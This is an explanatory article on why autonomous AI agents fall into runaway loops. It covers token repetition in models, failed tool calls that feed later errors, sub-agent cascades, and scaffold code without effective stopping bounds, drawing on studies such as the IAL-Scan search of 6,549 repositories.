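# Runaway loops and recursive sub-agent spawning in autonomous AI agents

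## How an AI agent runs in a loop

In an AI agent, a program repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model picks until the job is done. Developers use agents to fix software, search the web, answer customers and run experiments. A runaway is an agent run that keeps consuming resources, or keeps acting, after it has stopped making useful progress or has left its assigned task. It uses the same loop as an ordinary run. For example, an agent may try the same broken command for hours, or start sub-agents that start sub-agents of their own.

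### One pass through the loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it can't open a file or send an email on its own. The surrounding program, called the scaffold, supplies that ability. Along with the user's request, the scaffold sends the model a list of tools, such as a web search, a shell command or a database write, and the format for requesting each one, known as a tool call. When the model's output contains a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, in a repeating cycle called the agent loop.

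Suppose a developer types, "The date test in this project fails. Fix it." The scaffold adds that request to its standing instructions and the tool list, and sends the whole text to the model. Nothing in the text shows what is wrong, so the model outputs a tool call to run the tests. The scaffold runs them on the developer's computer and gets an error because there is no month 13. It adds the tool call and the error to the text and calls the model again. On this second call, the model requests the file that handles dates. The code in that file swaps day and month, so on the third call the model requests an edit. On the fourth it runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fifth it writes a short message telling the developer that the bug is fixed. That output contains no tool call, so the scaffold ends the run.

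The text a model receives on one call is its context. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold resends the history each time. By the fifth call, the context holds everything from the first four. Providers measure text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and bill for both input and output tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore count both when measuring an agent's token use in *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?* Every model has a maximum context size, called its context window.

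Reduced to essentials, the scaffold is six lines long:

```
context = instructions + tool list + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output contains no tool call: stop
    result = run(tool call)
    context = context + output + result
```

This program stops only when the model's output ends the run. The model selects that action from the same text it uses to select any other, such as reading a file or running a test. If the tests had kept failing for a reason outside the project, such as a missing password, nothing in these six lines would have prevented a sixtieth attempt. A developer can add a bound, which is a limit in code that stops the loop regardless of the model's output. Without an effective bound, a loop can in principle run forever.

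Agents answer many requests without using a tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, used at least one external tool in one week of June 2026, compared with 21.9% of turns in the chatbot ChatGPT. A turn here is everything the agent does in response to one user message, so it can contain one model call or many.

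### From AutoGPT to coding agents

The loop became famous in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the games and software company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on March 30, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. The user typed in a goal, and OpenAI's GPT-4 split it into subtasks and worked through them. The README of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* described the program as chaining together model "thoughts" to pursue the user's goal, and as one of the first examples of GPT-4 running fully autonomously.

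AutoGPT, the first popular agent program, normally paused for the user's approval before each action. Its command line had a "continuous" option that let it run without approval at each step, according to Packt's *What is continuous mode?*, part of a handbook on the software. AutoGPT could also start other agents and give them tasks.

BabyAGI, an open-source script from the same spring, worked from a to-do list. It had the model carry out the top task. After each task, it asked the model to write new tasks based on the result and reprioritize the list. The list would empty only if the model stopped proposing tasks, and a language model asked for new tasks will usually supply some.

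Agents that take on a specific job from a person have largely replaced both designs. AutoGPT has become a platform on which users build and manage agents, as its later README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT*, shows. Much of the everyday use is now in coding agents such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, where a run normally ends with an answer to the request. These agents still run the loop in the six lines above. Their models are much stronger than GPT-4 was, so far more passes through the loop accomplish something, and people have more reason to leave the agents running.

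### Why agents start other agents

A long task fills the context with stale material, such as files the model needed once and errors it has since fixed. One way to avoid this is to use sub-agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts and delegates a task to, and it has its own context.

Suppose the main agent has to find every use of an outdated function in a large project. It could read four hundred files itself and include their text in every later call, or it could give a sub-agent a one-sentence assignment to do the search. The sub-agent reads the files in a fresh context, returns a list of eleven places and ends, so the main agent's context grows only by the length of the list. Several sub-agents can also save time by searching different parts of the project at once.

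An agent starts a sub-agent through a tool call. The model outputs a request that describes the task, the scaffold opens a new loop, and the sub-agent's final message comes back as the result. The main agent typically sees little besides that message, which can be the same short paragraph whether the sub-agent failed for three hours or for one minute. If the scaffold gives sub-agents the same tool, they can start sub-agents of their own, and delegation can cascade.

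### Long runs on purpose

A long run alone is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. In *OpenAI Codex usage data shows developers delegating complex tasks*, the blogger Rhodes quotes an OpenAI post reporting that developers hand over their long, hard tasks and let Codex work on them while they sleep. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that a model worked for 19 days without human intervention on one of the largest tasks in the group's MirrorCode benchmark. The run cost $2,600.

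A huge bill is also weak evidence of a runaway loop. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* covers a usage dashboard that the developer Peter Steinberger posted in 2026. Roughly 100 Codex agents, run by a team of three, had used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests over 30 days. On average, each agent sent a request about every 34 seconds, with about 79,000 tokens per request. The team ran the agents deliberately, to review proposed code changes, look for security holes and remove duplicate bug reports, but someone who saw only the usage figures might have shut them down. OpenAI, Steinberger's employer, covered the cost.

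Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* is a first-hand account of agents at a startup that were fixing style errors, merge conflicts and outdated dependencies. One colleague was shipping 30 code changes a day. Emails about overage charges piled up before Pike added up the spending, which came to $10,000 a week. By Pike's account the agents were doing useful work, so this was not a runaway in the sense defined above. But the people had lost track of the bill, and they would have been just as slow to notice a real runaway.

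Useful iteration makes progress, while a runaway loop continues without it. When an agent edits a file and reruns the tests, the result gives it new information. Rerunning them with nothing changed and getting the same error uses another call without adding any. Many cases are less clear. An agent that makes a new edit and gets a new error each time may be getting closer to the bug or further from it. Elapsed time and token counts don't show which, so a person or another program has to examine what the run has produced.

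### Three forms of runaway

In the simplest runaway loop, a single agent's model requests an action that fails, then requests it again, perhaps with a trivial variation. There is only one loop, and each pass adds to the waste.

Agents that prompt each other can keep running even when none of them is stuck. In the six-line program, an output without a tool call ends the run. But if two agents are connected so that each one's final message becomes the other's next request, the exchange has no stopping condition. For example, a shop's ordering agent might thank a supplier's sales agent, receive a polite reply and answer it. The exchange could continue all night, even though each turn ends as its designer intended.

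In the remaining form, one agent starts several sub-agents and some of those start more, so the number of loops grows as well as the number of passes through each. A human observer can lose track of this form fastest, because many agents may be working before the first has reported back. The forms can also combine, as when a sub-agent gets stuck repeating itself and the main agent starts a replacement that gets stuck in the same place.

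### How common long and parallel runs have become

Running several agents at once was still unusual outside the AI companies in mid-2026. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex agents each user had working at the same time in the week before June 11, ignoring overlaps shorter than 30 seconds. They found that 63.9% of users on personal accounts and 67.4% of those on organizational accounts never had two running at once. Among OpenAI's own workers, the share was 10.7%, and about 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point that week.

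Runtimes show the same divide. On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the figure was about 71 hours in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, and it had risen by nearly 88% since early April. (OpenAI's companion post, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), gives a looser figure of over 60 hours.) The measure counts time an agent spends stuck on one error the same as productive time. It also includes gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses, so an agent waiting on a slow tool counts as active. It leaves out batch scripts, where I would expect to find many unattended loops, though there is no way to check.

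OpenAI is also an unusual workplace. Its staff face no limits on how much AI they use, and the study warns against treating the company as typical.

Still, daily runtime at the 99th percentile also grew among outside users over the study period, by roughly 25% for organizational users and about 50% for individuals. Individuals are also assigning longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of them sent Codex at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%, though a model estimated these durations from a small sample of users.

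Spending has climbed faster still. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of agent computation a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). These figures use the prices an outside customer would pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be quite different. Even the median is more than four times the daily cost of the 19-day MirrorCode run. A chart from the report, highlighted by the programmer Simon Willison, shows the median near zero in February, leveling off at around $150 in early summer and rising steeply from late July. In October, Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* based its estimate on trend lines fitted to the researchers' usage. That pace can't last long, since it would multiply spending about 4,000 times in a year. But it had not obviously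 ended by November, when Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day.

Human attention has not kept pace with the amount of work agents do. As of mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work in its research organization for every day of human work. People were still steering much of that work. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

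## Why a model repeats a step that has already failed

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token based on the text in its context. After a failed step, that text includes the tool call and the error it produced. Models often try something else at this point, as a person probably would. But the same text also makes another identical call more likely, and sometimes the error doesn't indicate what else to try.

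### Repetition feeds on itself

Language models repeated themselves long before they used tools. GPT-2 and other models of its generation could write the same sentence over and over, especially under greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most likely next token. People almost never do this. In a large collection of Wikipedia text, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one immediately before.

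Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, looked for the cause of repetition in a model about the size of the larger GPT-2 versions. They gave it a sentence repeated up to 100 times and tracked the probability of each word. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. "Oranges", for example, is more likely after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. Further copies raised the probabilities more, until they leveled off. The effect appeared even with strings of random words, though probabilities rose faster in ordinary sentences. Text produced by greedy decoding already has high probability, so the model is especially likely to repeat it.

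A scaffold normally adds each failed tool call to the context word for word, which supplies the first copy. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether the error message cancels the effect. The experiment used six small models and a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan took calls with a typical mistake, such as a missing argument, and compared their probability before the attempt with their probability once the context recorded the call and its error:

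```
gain = log P(failed call | context before) - log P(failed call | context after)
```

The record of a failed call made all six models more likely to repeat it. The gain, which is negative when the record encourages a repeat, averaged about −1.03 per token. That multiplies the odds of each token in the failed call by about 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Under greedy decoding, the models never produced the failed call before the failure, but afterward they reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases.

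Gumaan then swapped the error for a neutral acknowledgment that didn't indicate success or failure. The text of the call alone still accounted for 83% of the effect, so a clearer error message can't help much. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help either. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had led to the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

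The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and commercial agents run on far larger ones. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. If the trend continued, the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which one of the six models is left out. Gumaan argues against relying on the estimate.

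### Easy steps crowd out hard ones

Severe looping had faded in ordinary chat models, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls randomness, and zero amounts to greedy decoding. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared in it at least 20 times.

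Every reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperature. At temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose written reasoning it was trained on, looped in 4%. Pipis and colleagues attribute this difference to imperfect learning, since a student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop no more than its teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, with 51% of the hardest causing loops compared with 13% of the easiest.

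One of their explanations is that the student loops when it can't tell which next step is correct. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and starts over 30% of the time. The student has learned that some step forward belongs here, but it can't tell which of five candidates is right, so the best it can do is split the 70% evenly and give each one 14%. Starting over is easy to learn, so it keeps its full 30%. Moving forward is still more likely overall, but starting over is now the most likely single action. Under greedy decoding, the student starts over, arrives at the same point and does it again.

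Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a path-finding puzzle built this way, with five paths leading out of a junction. Under greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in 5.48% of puzzles, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. In an easier puzzle, the model easily identified the right path, and the loops nearly disappeared.

Loops also appeared when no choice was hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the model only had to try the five paths in any order until one worked. It slightly preferred some paths, and this preference persisted each time it returned to the junction. Under greedy decoding, it went down its most-visited path almost 12 times on average and solved 44% of the puzzles. With some randomness, it solved about 99%.

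Once a loop has started, the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured can lock it in. When one training example in a thousand showed endless looping, the puzzle model behaved normally at first. But after it had looped a few times, the probability of another lap climbed toward certainty. (The puzzle figures here come from a corrected version of the paper. A reader had found a flaw in how the team trained the small models, and the main conclusions survived retraining.)

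Randomness reduces repetition without fixing its cause. In a variant of the hard puzzle that allowed some exploration, the model at temperature 1 still wrote 67.4 tokens on average, where a perfect learner would need 24.6. The same arithmetic plausibly applies to agents, though these experiments didn't test that. After a failed login, there may be a dozen sensible next steps, each with a small share of the probability, and trying the login again is always an option.

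### Earlier errors lead to new ones

An agent's history can make it perform worse even when it never repeats a call exactly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task so simple that any failure had to come from execution. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

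All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below a 50% chance within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could explain the fall in accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at that turn, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning,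 and increasing model size didn't eliminate it.

Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their written reasoning never referred back to those answers. This is good news, since most current agents run on reasoning models. But the models could ignore their past mistakes in this task, whereas an agent fixing a bug has to look back at what it tried.

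Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They caution that deciding which steps in such runs count as errors is subjective.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) estimates how much failed attempts hurt later ones on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. If three attempts at each bug were independent, at least one would succeed 98.6% of the time, but the actual figure was 81.2%. Yang's model reproduces that figure by assuming that a failed attempt left in the context makes errors at each step 7.1 times as likely. However, there would also be a gap if some bugs were too hard for the agent, because no number of attempts would fix them,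 whether or not the old failures stayed in the context.

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) found that restarting coding agents with a fresh context changed how they failed but didn't raise their success rate. If old failures in the context were the main problem, removing them should have helped. They may well contribute, but they can't be the whole explanation for agents that stay stuck.

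### Feedback that gives no reason to change course

Retrying a failed step is sometimes right, since a network request that timed out may work a second later. But a model can't tell from an error that just reads "request failed" whether retrying might help. An empty search result can likewise mean either that nothing matches or that the search is broken.

A model sometimes repeats a failed step because the failure changed nothing it can see. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) had a language model work on a mechanical puzzle with locked joints. When the model tried to move a locked joint, the puzzle looked the same as before, so the next call contained nothing new to suggest a different move. Trials with more repeated action sequences succeeded less often, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation alone can't show that looping caused the failures, since an agent with no idea what to do will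 both loop and fail. But Gumaan points out that blurring what the model observed improved its success by up to 2.85 times, apparently by breaking up the loops.

Success messages can mislead too. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) is a first-hand account from the data company Funnel, whose agent uses internal databases to answer questions. Running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the agent executed the same query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another, and every call succeeded. In one of these runs, it was trying to get more data than the tool's 20-row preview could show.

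A hypothetical run of the same kind shows how the causes combine. An analyst asks for the average refund on the 312 orders customers returned in September.

On turn 1, the model queries all 312 refunds. The tool reports success and displays 20 rows, without indicating that 20 is the most it ever displays.

On turn 2, the context contains a request for 312 refunds, a correct query and the 20 rows it returned, but nothing that explains why there are so few rows. The model requests the same query again, as it might after a network fault, and gets the same 20 rows.

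By turn 3, the context holds two copies of the query, and they make a third likelier. The model requests it once more.

On turn 4, the model tries a variation and asks for up to 1,000 rows. The database returns all 312, but the tool cuts them to 20, so a sensible idea appears to have failed.

On turn 5, the model returns to the original query. The context contains three copies of it, each followed by a report of success.

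If the tool had printed "showing 20 of 312 rows", the model would probably have queried the database for the average and finished on turn 2 or 3.

Users of Google's models have described similar loops. In a thread titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro* on the company's developer forum, one user reported that the model sometimes kept calling a tool for hours, in one case for 37 hours, although each call succeeded. When the user ran the same prompt again a few minutes later, it finished within seconds. That user's app made 83 calls to the model in one day, which cost more than £400. Another user saw Gemini 2.5 Flash repeat calls in almost 70% of interactions from November 4, 2025. After adding a product to a shopping cart and receiving confirmation, the model would try to add it again, even when the tool returned a message that identical calls weren't allowed. These are individual users' accounts, and Google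 asked in the thread for code to reproduce the problem but didn't offer a diagnosis.

Losing the history can be as bad as keeping too much of it. When a long run approaches the limit of the context window, many scaffolds replace the older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out a failed attempt, the model may well try the same idea again. A bug in Claude Code had a related effect. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, which summarizes Anthropic's postmortem, a change on March 26, 2026, caused the program to erase the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had sat idle, instead of just once. Anthropic wrote that this made Claude "forgetful and repetitive", and fixed it on April 10.

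Some tasks can't be done, so an agent needs to be able to stop. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent whose tools had stopped responding. By turn 71 the model had concluded, correctly as far as it could tell, that it should give up, and it called the tool for giving up. The run didn't end, so the model stated that it intended to give up and called the tool again.

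An agent may keep going even when it reads the feedback correctly. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), the agents, some of them running on Claude Sonnet 5, rated their own search results as they went. They often kept searching after rating several results in a row useless, unless the scaffold forced them to stop.

### How often agents repeat themselves

The best-known count comes from MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems by researchers at UC Berkeley. They identified 14 types of failure by reading 150 traces, which are full records of runs, and human annotators agreed closely on the labels. A language model then labeled more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks. Step repetition was the most common type, at 15.7% of all labeled failures. In another 12.4%, agents didn't recognize the conditions for stopping. Both figures are shares of failures, so they can't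 be used to calculate what share of runs got stuck.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to more recent models and again found step repetition the most common failure, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But for Gemini 3 Flash, repetition appeared more often in successful traces (71%) than in failed ones (59%). Some of the repetition counted as failure is evidently ordinary work, such as rereading a file.

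Stricter definitions give lower numbers. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* counted only identical calls on three or more turns in a row, which one of its anonymized models made in 12.4% of runs. *SciAgentGym* (2026), which tests agents on scientific tools, measured what agents do right after an error. The median model responded to 32.9% of error signals and avoided an identical repeat only 35.7% of the time.

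How often a model repeats a step depends heavily on its scaffold. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered questions that required several lookups. When it chose one step at a time, it repeated an identical call at least once in 30 to 45% of tasks. When it planned the whole task first, it did so in 1.9% of tasks on one set of questions and 5.9% on another, with about the same accuracy in most settings. Published repetition rates for different models are hard to compare because they reflect the scaffold as well as the model.

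### Whether newer models loop less

Stronger models seem to get stuck less often when they face the same situation. Larger models looped less in experiments by Gumaan and by Pipis and colleagues, and *SciAgentGym* found that it was the weaker models that fell into repetitive calls. At Funnel, armincat randomly assigned tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task, and Opus averaged 11. Some of the agent's saved instructions referred to database tables that didn't exist, and Opus worked around most such problems.

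That is still a comparison between different models at one time. To support the claim about newer models, a study would have to run successive generations of one model on the same tasks in the same scaffold, and none of these did. The Gemini evidence comes closest, but it is mixed. Users complained about Gemini 2.5 in late 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash was still repeating failed calls in 2026, at a rate that depended mostly on how its scaffold made it plan.

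Bug reports are even harder to interpret as evidence about models. In another thread on Google's forum, *The browser subagent has been getting stuck in an infinite reasoning loop*, a user posted the reasoning of a sub-agent that needed to click a send button. The sub-agent kept switching between ways of clicking, writing "Wait" before each switch, and never clicked. The loop resembles those that Pipis and colleagues studied, but a faulty update to the product is the more likely cause, because other users replied that every model in the product, including Claude, had started doing the same thing within the past day or so.

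Newer models also work for longer, which can hide or cancel out an improvement in their reliability at each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in long-horizon work, and developers now leave such models running overnight. Suppose an older model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck at each step. If it runs for 50 steps, it gets stuck in about 4.9% of runs. A newer model with a 1 in 5,000 chance per step gets stuck in about 18% of runs if each lasts 1,000 steps. Its users would see more runaways even though the model had not become worse at noticing failure.

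Persistence makes the count even harder, because a model may have a good reason to keep going, and some training rewards it for not giving up. Stronger models may also fail in more varied ways. In the context experiment in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, 37 of the 38 usable failed code changes were different, so a program that checks for duplicate calls would have caught little.

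## Loops with no effective stopping limit

A model can repeat a failed step only while the scaffold keeps calling it, so a runaway also depends on the scaffold's code. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of thousands of agent projects for what they call infinite agentic loops. They define such a loop as a feedback path that can repeatedly reach costly or state-growing operations with no effective bound on that path.

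A feedback path is any route by which the result of a step leads back to the same step, such as a loop in the code, a function that calls itself, a retry after an error, or two agents that hand work to each other. Costly operations include model calls and tool calls. State-growing operations add to something that carries over to the next pass, usually the message history. "Infinite" means only that the code sets no limit, so the program has the fault even if most of its runs end normally.

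### A loop in the bisheng project

The main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project with its own code for calling models from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi. Simplified, the code looks like this:

```
finish_reason = none
while finish_reason is none or "tool_calls":
    result = model(messages)
    finish_reason = reason recorded in result
    for each tool call in result:
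        if the tool is web search:
            messages = messages + result + tool message
        else:
            break
return result
```

Each model output comes with a label called the finish reason. The program starts with this label empty so that the loop runs at least once, then calls the model and reads the new label. If the model has requested a web search, the label is "tool_calls", and the program adds the request and a tool message to the history. The `while` condition still holds, so the program calls the model again with the longer history. After 40 searches, the history has grown by 80 messages.

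As in the six-line program, the loop normally ends when the model answers without requesting a tool. The code has no maximum number of tool calls and no timeout, so it doesn't limit how long the loop can run if the model keeps requesting tools.

The `break` ends only the inner `for` loop. If the model requests some other tool, the program leaves that loop without adding anything to the history. The label is still "tool_calls", so the outer loop continues and the model receives exactly the same text again. At low temperature it will probably make the same request. The program also continues when the label is missing, even if the model has already answered.

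All of this happens inside a function that the rest of the program uses as if it were a single model call. If a developer limits the agent to 20 turns, a turn with 50 hidden model calls still counts as one.

### Which loop a bound covers

A program can therefore contain a limit and still have an infinite agentic loop. What matters is whether the limit applies to the path that repeats, which Hou and colleagues call bound coverage. Their example is a turn cap on an inner agent that leaves an outer evaluation cycle unlimited. In a program that has one agent write a report and another judge it, the code might be:

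```
repeat:
    report = run(writer, max turns = 10)
    if evaluator(report) is "accept": stop
```

The writer never takes more than 10 turns in one run, but each rejection starts a new run with a new allowance, so 300 rejections can lead to 3,000 turns without any run exceeding the cap. Limiting the outer loop to five attempts would limit the writer to 50 turns in total. A developer who checked only the writer's settings would see a sensible limit and miss the problem.

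Separate counters can also fail to stop a loop. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied workflows where a failed step can send work back to an earlier, completed step. This restores the attempts that the earlier steps had used. If each step also has its own limit on how many times it can send work back, two steps can keep sending work to each other forever without either counter reaching its limit.

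Their solution includes a single repair budget, R, for the whole workflow. The maximum number of attempts is then

```
(R + 1) × (sum of the attempts allowed at each step)
```

With three steps, four attempts at each and two repairs, that comes to 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. An operator can calculate this total before the run starts, but it holds only if the program enforces the limits. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six bounds in their own work that were declared but not enforced.

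Error handling needs limits as well. *FAOPs* (2026), a proposal for describing agent workflows formally, requires a finite maximum for every loop, including loops inside called components and error handlers. Under its rules, a timeout can't trigger unlimited retries.

### How IAL-Scan searches for them

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that checks an agent's code, without running it, for loops that have no effective stopping limit. An ordinary search for `while` would miss many of these loops because agent frameworks often hide the repetition. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can define a model step and a tool step and connect each to the other. The framework then repeats the two steps, although the developer never wrote a loop.

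IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common representation. It classes loops, retry rules and routing decisions as "controllers" because each can determine whether execution continues. The tool also records model and tool calls, additions to the history, exits and possible bounds. It has models of eight frameworks, so it can recognize the same behavior under different function names.

IAL-Scan then builds a graph whose edges show how execution moves from one recorded item to another. It searches for groups of nodes in which every node has a path to every other, since execution can loop within them. It discards harmless cycles, such as code that reads a list page by page, and keeps those that an agent can enter and that lead to operations that are costly or grow the state.

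For each remaining cycle, the tool checks whether a bound applies to the controller or to a part of the program that contains the whole path. A limit can fail this check because it is disabled, too weak or easy to bypass. In the bisheng code, the tool finds a loop, a model call and a growing history, and records that the exit depends on the model's output.

At the end, GPT-5.5 reviews the relevant pieces of code and can remove candidates that look harmless. It can't add any.

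### What the scan found

The search covered 6,549 Python repositories on GitHub containing 33.4 million lines of code. Each had at least one star, and the selection excluded tutorials and the frameworks themselves. IAL-Scan's code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the GPT-5.5 review cut these to 74. Hou and colleagues read the code for all 74 and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

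| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retrying after an error or rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation among several agents | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback from a runner, delegate or evaluator | 5 | 4 |

LiteRAG, one of the confirmed projects, has a planner that calls a model until it returns a plan the program can parse and accept. The code catches and discards parsing errors, and it repeats the same model call when a plan is rejected. The loop could run indefinitely if the model never produces the required format.

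In NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant, if the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and tries again, with no limit on retries. This is harmless if empty answers are rare accidents. But if something in the request causes them, the retries may continue indefinitely, because each one sends the same content plus one more message.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, in which the model returned empty answers, often after the agent had loaded a large set of files. Gemini CLI's developers added automatic retries, but the program stops retrying after several failures and shows the user an error.

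Some of the 68 failures had more than one root cause. In 28, a tool's result controlled whether the program retried, in 26 the model's output controlled when it stopped, and in 23 an exit was missing. The reviewers confirmed a failure only if it lacked a strong bound, so all 68 lacked one.

LangGraph and AutoGen (a framework for conversations among agents) account for 45 of the failures. They may be more popular among the projects in the search, and the study gives no failure rate per framework, so this count doesn't show that they are riskier than other frameworks.

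Hou and colleagues list "API cost exhaustion" as an impact of 65 of the 68 failures, meaning that the code could run up charges. Confirming a failure required reading the code, but not observing a runaway loop or a bill.

### How many it may have missed

The 47 projects make up about 0.7% of the 6,549. This figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how common these loops are.

IAL-Scan's precision was 91.9%, with 68 of its 74 reports correct. The other six projects did have a bound, but in a place the tool couldn't recognize, such as a framework's default setting. Precision doesn't account for the loops a tool misses, so a tool that correctly reported one loop and missed ten others would still have 100% precision.

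Hou and colleagues checked for failures that IAL-Scan had missed. They ran two other methods on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had found candidates, examined 239 places that only those methods had flagged, and found seven real failures. Their comparison table still lists zero misses for IAL-Scan because it counts only the 68 failures that IAL-Scan had found. They did not run the other two methods on the remaining 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates.

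The GPT-5.5 review probably removed some real failures too. When the team repeated the process on those 264 projects, the code analysis found the same 340 candidates each time, but the review kept only 64 of the 68 confirmed failures in the second run and 60 in the third. The published total comes from the first run, and the researchers describe manual review only for that run's 74 reports. A real failure that GPT-5.5 removed in the first run therefore had little chance of being counted.

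This variation also affects the ablation study, which switched off one component at a time. Without the bound check, IAL-Scan found 60 of the 68 failures, and without its models of the frameworks it found 61. Those losses are no larger than the drop between two runs of the complete tool, so they're weak evidence that either component helps find more failures. The effect on false alarms is much clearer. They rose from 6 to 215 without the framework models and to 272 without the GPT-5.5 review, but only to 10 without the bound check, perhaps because the GPT-5.5 review also checked for bounds.

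IAL-Scan did better than the comparison methods, although the test favored it. Codex, also running on GPT-5.5, made 140 reports that identified 50 of the 68 failures, and it used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan. It hit a three-minute limit or an error in 75 of the 264 projects, so more time might have helped. GPT-5.5 found only 23 failures when given one file at a time, but it read at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters of each.

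IAL-Scan also covers only Python projects built with the eight frameworks, and it handles custom schedulers and stopping rules that depend on outside systems poorly. Public repositories also differ from companies' private code in ways this study can't measure. The true share of agent projects with such a loop is probably higher than 0.7%, but nobody has the data to estimate by how much.

### Loops that the source code doesn't reveal

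The search deliberately excluded runs that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code. An agent with a 500-turn limit has an effective bound, so the search does not flag it, even though the agent could repeat the same useless query for 499 turns. Funnel's agent similarly ran one successful query 254 times.

*DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat if the agent has already made the same tool call with the same arguments and received the same result. In one example, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark it as visited. The agent searched three times without marking anything, so it got the same coordinates three times.

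The two definitions can classify the same agent differently. The bisheng program could make a hundred different web searches without repeating a step in the *DeLoop* sense, while a carefully limited program could repeat one on its second turn. *DeLoop* counts even a single repeat as a loop, so it will include some harmless double-checking.

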